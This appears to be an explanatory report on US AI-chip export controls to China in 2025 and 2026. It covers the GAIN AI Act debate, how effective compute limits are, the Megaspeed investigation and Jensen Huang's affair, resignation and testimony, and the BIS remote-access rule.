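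Critics replied that the procedure itself would be harmful. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* compared the bill to Biden's withdrawn worldwide licensing rule and objected that the bill covered even old chips designed to comply with earlier controls. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) predicted that the bill would speed up China's own AI effort and stop American chipmakers from getting a fair market price. The White House warned that foreign buyers would turn to other suppliers.

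The Senate passed its defence bill with the amendment on 9 October 2025, but Congress left the amendment out of the final version that December. The January 2026 rule kept part of the idea by making exporters show that their sales would not reduce the supply for American customers. This is close to what Banks had asked for, except that BIS would decide and American buyers got no right to intervene. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 later that month for Mast's AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block chip exports to adversaries and ban Blackwell sales to China for two years. Sacks opposed the bill and, according to ArcaMax, endorsed a post that said it would handicap Trump in dealing with China.

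### Does limiting China's compute work?

The H200 episode exposed a weakness in Huang's argument. Selling chips to China makes it dependent only if Beijing allows it, and in 2026 Beijing mostly didn't. His defenders can answer that Chinese officials had already learned from years of restrictions not to rely on American suppliers. Tobin's reporting in the Times gives them some support, since he found that the restrictions had pushed China to make everything it needs for advanced AI. But Tobin also reported, in *Some Biden-era officials say access to Nvidia chips could help China's AI*, that Chinese AI companies could use Nvidia's chips to keep up while Chinese chipmakers improved, and then stop using Nvidia's. In that case the sales would give China time to catch up without making it dependent for long.

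The 2026 evidence on China's own chip supply favours the people who want limits. In November Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Chinese chipmakers had therefore not filled the gap even four years after the first controls. However, two sites are a poor guide to national totals. Huawei's low output may also be due more to the controls on chipmaking equipment than to the ban on Nvidia's products, so a supporter of Huang could accept all of Epoch AI's numbers and still want to sell China the H200.

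Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the gap in data centres would suggest. *U.S. Lifts Ban on AI Chips for China* presented this as a sign that the controls had been "largely ineffective so far" and cited DeepSeek-R1, a strong model that DeepSeek developed at low cost. R1 is a poor example, because the same article says DeepSeek trained it partly on H20s, which Nvidia was selling legally.

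Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, is a better objection. It gives the developer some of the benefit of a rival's compute without owning the chips. In April 2026 Mast and Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, listed it with smuggling and remote access as ways China was cheating, and said after a classified briefing that the controls had strengthened America's lead (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). They published none of the evidence from the briefing. In November Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, limits on chips are much less effective unless American companies also guard their models. But distillation still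 requires someone else to build the stronger model first.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added a complication in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that better algorithms, more than additional compute, had driven the recent growth in what models can do, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Reuters has reported that several big Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s. If such a company ran them at 40 percent of their top speed, a reasonable figure for large training runs, 10²⁶ operations would take

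10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 25 million seconds

or about 290 days. With the 75,000 Nvidia chips that BIS approved for each of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, it would take 39 days. The controls therefore can't keep a large Chinese company from training one model on that scale, provided it knows how.

Most of the expense is in learning how to train a model. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers find better algorithms by running many experiments, most of which fail. They need still more chips to serve their users. A company that uses all 10,000 of its H200s for a single ten-month training run has none left for experiments or users during that time.

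## Megaspeed and Jensen Huang

Megaspeed is a Singapore data centre company that split off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming firm, in 2023 and then bought billions of dollars of Nvidia hardware. In October 2025 the Times reported that US officials were examining whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. It also reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had socialised with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive who is not related to him.

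### How the reporters built the story

In August 2025, Tripp Mickle began hearing talk in the technology industry about Megaspeed, a company he hadn't heard of before. *How the NY Times broke its NVIDIA story* (Roush, 2026) excerpts an interview in which Mickle and Ana Swanson described their reporting to a Times colleague. They found a LinkedIn photograph of Jensen Huang sitting beside Alice Huang at a 2024 industry party in Taiwan, then more pictures and videos of the two from that party and a 2025 dinner. They also did a lot of research in Chinese and discovered that US officials were already investigating Megaspeed for smuggling. For Swanson, the clincher was a set of trade records showing "truly massive" shipments of Blackwell hardware from California to Malaysia.

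The two people knew each other, as the photographs showed, and trade records traced the hardware to Malaysia, but none of this evidence showed that any chips reached China.

Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, summarised the article four days after it appeared, in a letter to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The chips had reached Megaspeed through a subsidiary of Inspur (apparently Aivres), according to Senator Cotton's office (2025). Megaspeed's offices in Malaysia and Singapore were nearly empty, and the few employees there rarely saw the executives, who mostly lived in China. US officials had found export-controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Nobody had smuggled those chips to China, but a company that rents out computing power earns nothing from boxed hardware, so officials had reason to wonder who the chips were for.

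Cotton's letter asked Lutnick to investigate the affair but also called it "yet another case of diversion", which assumed the answer to the question he was asking. The Commerce Department had already opened an investigation in 2024.

When the Times first called in September 2025, Jensen Huang objected to the suggestion that he and Alice Huang were close, and Nvidia insisted that they had only a business relationship. The Times described the call in an article on 15 November 2026, which Business Standard also ran as *The secret Jensen Huang kept for more than a year* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and said that it follows US and local laws on shipping advanced technology, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

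### What Megaspeed bought and where it went

Published figures for Megaspeed's dealings range from $2 billion to $13.3 billion because they count different things. The Times's November account gives the $2 billion figure. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026) gives the Times's later figure, which comes from trade records. International Business Times' *Megaspeed Made $13 Billion Worth of Deals With Nvidia for AI-Related Hardware* (2026) gives the $13.3 billion figure, which Reuters took from internal company documents.

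| Figure | Who reported it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than $2 billion | The Times | Nvidia technology that Megaspeed had bought by autumn 2025 |
| At least $4.8 billion | The Times, from ImportGenius trade records | AI equipment containing Nvidia chips that a sister company in Malaysia bought from June 2024 to February 2026 |
| $13.3 billion | Reuters, from internal company documents | Contracts that Megaspeed recorded for Nvidia AI hardware |

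The figures can't be added together. The first two probably overlap, and a contract may cover hardware that never arrived. The $4.8 billion probably also overlaps with the $5.6 billion of exports that the Times traced to Aivres. Both totals come from ImportGenius data for almost the same months, and according to Cotton's summary, an Inspur subsidiary supplied Megaspeed.

The US government says Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, and according to Cotton's summary, Megaspeed's orders stopped that summer. Yet the sister company kept buying until February 2026, and the Times wrote that Nvidia kept doing business with Megaspeed even after the October 2025 article. One possible explanation is that the list named Megaspeed but not its affiliates, which could still buy Nvidia-based servers from manufacturers. If so, the list did little to stop the trade. Jensen Huang gave this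 explanation some support in December 2026, when he told senators that Nvidia was still investigating affiliates it had learned about from recent reporting.

Selling the hardware to Megaspeed was not illegal, as International Business Times noted. Whether there was a crime would depend on what Megaspeed did with it, and there is little public evidence about that. *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. The listing also covers six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Officials cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in" diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) noted that they did not say any diversion had occurred.

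The strongest evidence that restricted chips reached people around Megaspeed is the Times's December discovery of nearly 400 servers, pledged as loan collateral by Chinese companies with ties to Alice Huang. But Super Micro and Gigabyte made those servers, while the supply route in Cotton's letter ran through an Inspur subsidiary, so it is unclear whether they ever belonged to Megaspeed. They would also account for very little of its buying. Epoch AI's estimate of the manufacturer's price in the Shenzhen deal works out at about $25,000 per chip. At that price the servers' 3,200 or so chips would have cost

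3,200 × $25,000 = $80 million

or less than 2 percent of $4.8 billion. The rest may have stayed in Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies could lawfully rent it. In that case Epoch AI's tally of suspected smuggling, which includes the Megaspeed allegations, is too high.

### Unnamed officials and the halted inquiry

On 29 October 2026 the Times reported that US officials had concluded that Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing. It later described her as secretly working with China's top spy agency. The report relied on anonymous people briefed on classified surveillance, and on other officials and industry sources. The White House, the CIA and the National Security Agency declined to comment. According to Shanklin (2026), in *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang may have been the target*, President Trump reportedly chose to do nothing in response.

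Jensen Huang told Bloomberg the same day that Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed were "normal and not unusual". John Rizzo, the Nvidia spokesman, said Megaspeed had received ordinary business information and no trade secrets. Nvidia said it had investigated and debunked the claims of diversion. Megaspeed said its current leaders had hired outside lawyers to investigate and would cooperate with the US government. It later said Alice Huang had left in 2025, according to PBS News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). China called the spying claims smears.

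Nobody outside the government can check this claim, because the surveillance behind it is secret. Some of the people who talk to reporters about such surveillance also have an interest in the outcome. The Times described a feud between Lutnick and several senior officials, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that his department had been pressing Commerce for months to stop the flow of technology to China. Officials on Bessent's side stood to gain from the story.

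On the other hand, two things the Times reported despite Nvidia's denials, or before any official would confirm them, turned out to be true. The government later acknowledged the Megaspeed investigation on the record, and Jensen Huang admitted that the relationship was more than business. This is a good reason to trust the reporters' sources in general, but it is weaker support for the spying claim, since a person can have an affair with a chief executive and run a suspicious company without working for an intelligence service.

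On 9 November, Swanson and Devlin Barrett reported that the Commerce Department had stopped its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the agents. Stanciuc (2026) summarised their sources' accounts in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*. In August 2025 Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, emailed the agents to say that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had given Nvidia permission to get in touch about the case. The agents declined to meet Teter and forwarded the emails to Kessler. Kessler told them to keep handling the case strictly by the book, according to a Commerce official. Some officials nevertheless thought the contact broke procedure and might damage any prosecution. Commerce then paused its investigation at the Justice Department's request, and Justice took over.

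The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published their own chronology on 17 November to correct what they called inaccurate reporting. Commerce investigators had asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation "following this enforcement action". The departments did not mention Teter's email or identify any specific error in the reporting.

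These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In both, Commerce investigated first and Justice took over, and the official chronology gives no date for the handover, so it could have come after the August email. They differ on what the handover meant. A transfer to criminal prosecutors normally makes a case more serious, and Kessler's reply, if the official quoted it correctly, gives no sign that he wanted to protect Nvidia. The Times's headline, reproduced in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), places the halt after Nvidia's intervention and leaves readers to assume that one caused the other, which the reported facts don't prove.

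They do justify asking why an official would let a lawyer for a company that had sold to a suspect approach the investigators. Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026) reported that Democrats in Congress had begun examining whether Nvidia's contacts had influenced the case. Megaspeed still faced no public charges by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

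### Resignation and return

On the weekend of 7 and 8 November 2026, as the Times prepared to publish more about the relationship, Jensen Huang told Nvidia's general counsel that he had had an affair with Alice Huang. For 13 months the company had defended its dealings with Megaspeed partly on his word that they involved nothing personal. Teter apparently hadn't known about the affair when he emailed the Commerce agents.

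Nvidia's board announced an independent investigation on 8 November. It said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets, and that it had confidence in Huang. According to Nvidia, its independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney, and his law firm two days later to carry out the investigation.

In October 2025, the Times reported that US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips, had helped China evade export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted. The reporting did not show that Huang knew of any smuggling.

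On 23 November the board voted unanimously to bring him back. Nvidia said the board was now satisfied with his candour and, after hearing from senior levels of the US government, was confident that his return posed no national security risk. The investigation would continue. The board had also set up a committee on national security and export controls, and the company was looking for a chief compliance officer. It was odd to reinstate him before Kim's inquiry had finished, since the inquiry was supposed to establish some of the facts that the board was now relying on officials to vouch for. Hours after the announcement, the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed.

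The next day, Attorney General Todd Blanche said federal agencies had reached a "collective consensus" that the affair had created no security risk, according to Gooding's *DOJ Pressed on Trump’s Claim Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Was ‘Exonerated’*. This doesn't contradict the Times's intelligence story, because Alice Huang could have worked for China without learning anything important. When reporters asked whether the Justice Department had investigated Jensen Huang, Blanche said he didn't understand the question. Three people told Reuters that the department had never opened a formal investigation of him, according to Raw Story's *Todd Blanche cleared Nvidia CEO without ever opening formal probe into him* (2026).

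### What Huang told Congress

House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and two days later he testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee. He acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled," he said. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, reported that he said the smuggling happened after manufacturers had built the chips into computers and sold them to data centres and cloud companies.

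His claims about Megaspeed were more careful. In his prepared statement he said that Nvidia had complied with the export laws and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it *believed* was diverting them. He added that "to the best of my knowledge" Megaspeed did not divert chips to China. These statements could all be true even if Megaspeed was a smuggling operation. Nvidia had reason for suspicion by May 2025, when the Commerce Department asked for its sales records. It remains unproven what Huang knew before then, and whether anyone at Nvidia realised that Megaspeed's affiliates were still buying afterwards.

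Jensen Huang also disputed the spying claim. According to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, read back his statements that he had never given Alice Huang sensitive information and "did not believe she was a Chinese intelligence asset". Gallego replied that spies also influence their targets, and pointed out that Jensen Huang had been seeing her while he was lobbying Congress. This is a fair point, but Jensen Huang had commercial reasons to want sales to China whatever she said to him.

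Senators from both parties were hostile. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, raised a possible "cover-up", and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren called the matter a "huge national security scandal", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, asked whether Huang had misled the board. Huang answered that he "did not volunteer" his affairs and that until recently the directors had not asked him directly. Ricketts said he didn't believe a word of it and called for subpoenas of the directors. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he failed to appear on 17 December.

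On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Blanche repeated this on 6 December, saying there was "absolutely" no evidence of a crime (ABC News, *Blanche*, 2026). The chair of the House China committee said Huang was not credible (Stanciuc, *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes*, 2026). The department's assurance would be more convincing if it had formally investigated Huang, but it still has some value because prosecutors had been running a criminal investigation of his customer and might have come across evidence against Nvidia.

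### The remote access rule

Four days after Huang resigned, BIS filed a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.

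The threshold uses the same performance score as the 2022 rules, added up over all the chips that serve these customers. Above a total of 12 million, the seller needs a licence. An H200 scores 15,824, so the limit works out at

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

or about 95 servers. That is low enough to catch much smaller operations than Megaspeed. The 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech used in Jakarta would exceed it about three times over even if each were only as fast as an H200. BIS also counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't escape by spreading one customer's work over several connected sites.

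The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Shipments from California to Malaysia like those the reporters found would now generally need a licence. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. (Inquisitr mistook this deadline for the date the whole rule takes effect.) Enforcement will be difficult because the main requirement depends on what the seller knows about its customers' customers. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out Nvidia's chips, Huang said that knowing the end users was "a real problem", since "they're not my customers".

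The timing could suggest that the Times's reporting led to the rule, and the paper came close to claiming this. On 15 November, just before the rule was filed, it reported that the revelations about Huang had set off a "cascade of events" that included the administration's reconsideration of export rules. Morrison Foerster also mentions worldwide attention to chip diversion as background and notes that some of the changes were unexpected.

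But officials and legislators had wanted limits on remote access long before the scandal. The House had passed its bill in January, and the law firm Wiley called the new rule "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention Megaspeed, but it includes the unusual detail that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. That fits Bessent's complaint that Commerce had been too slow. The argument was under way before the scandal, which may well have helped his side win it that month.
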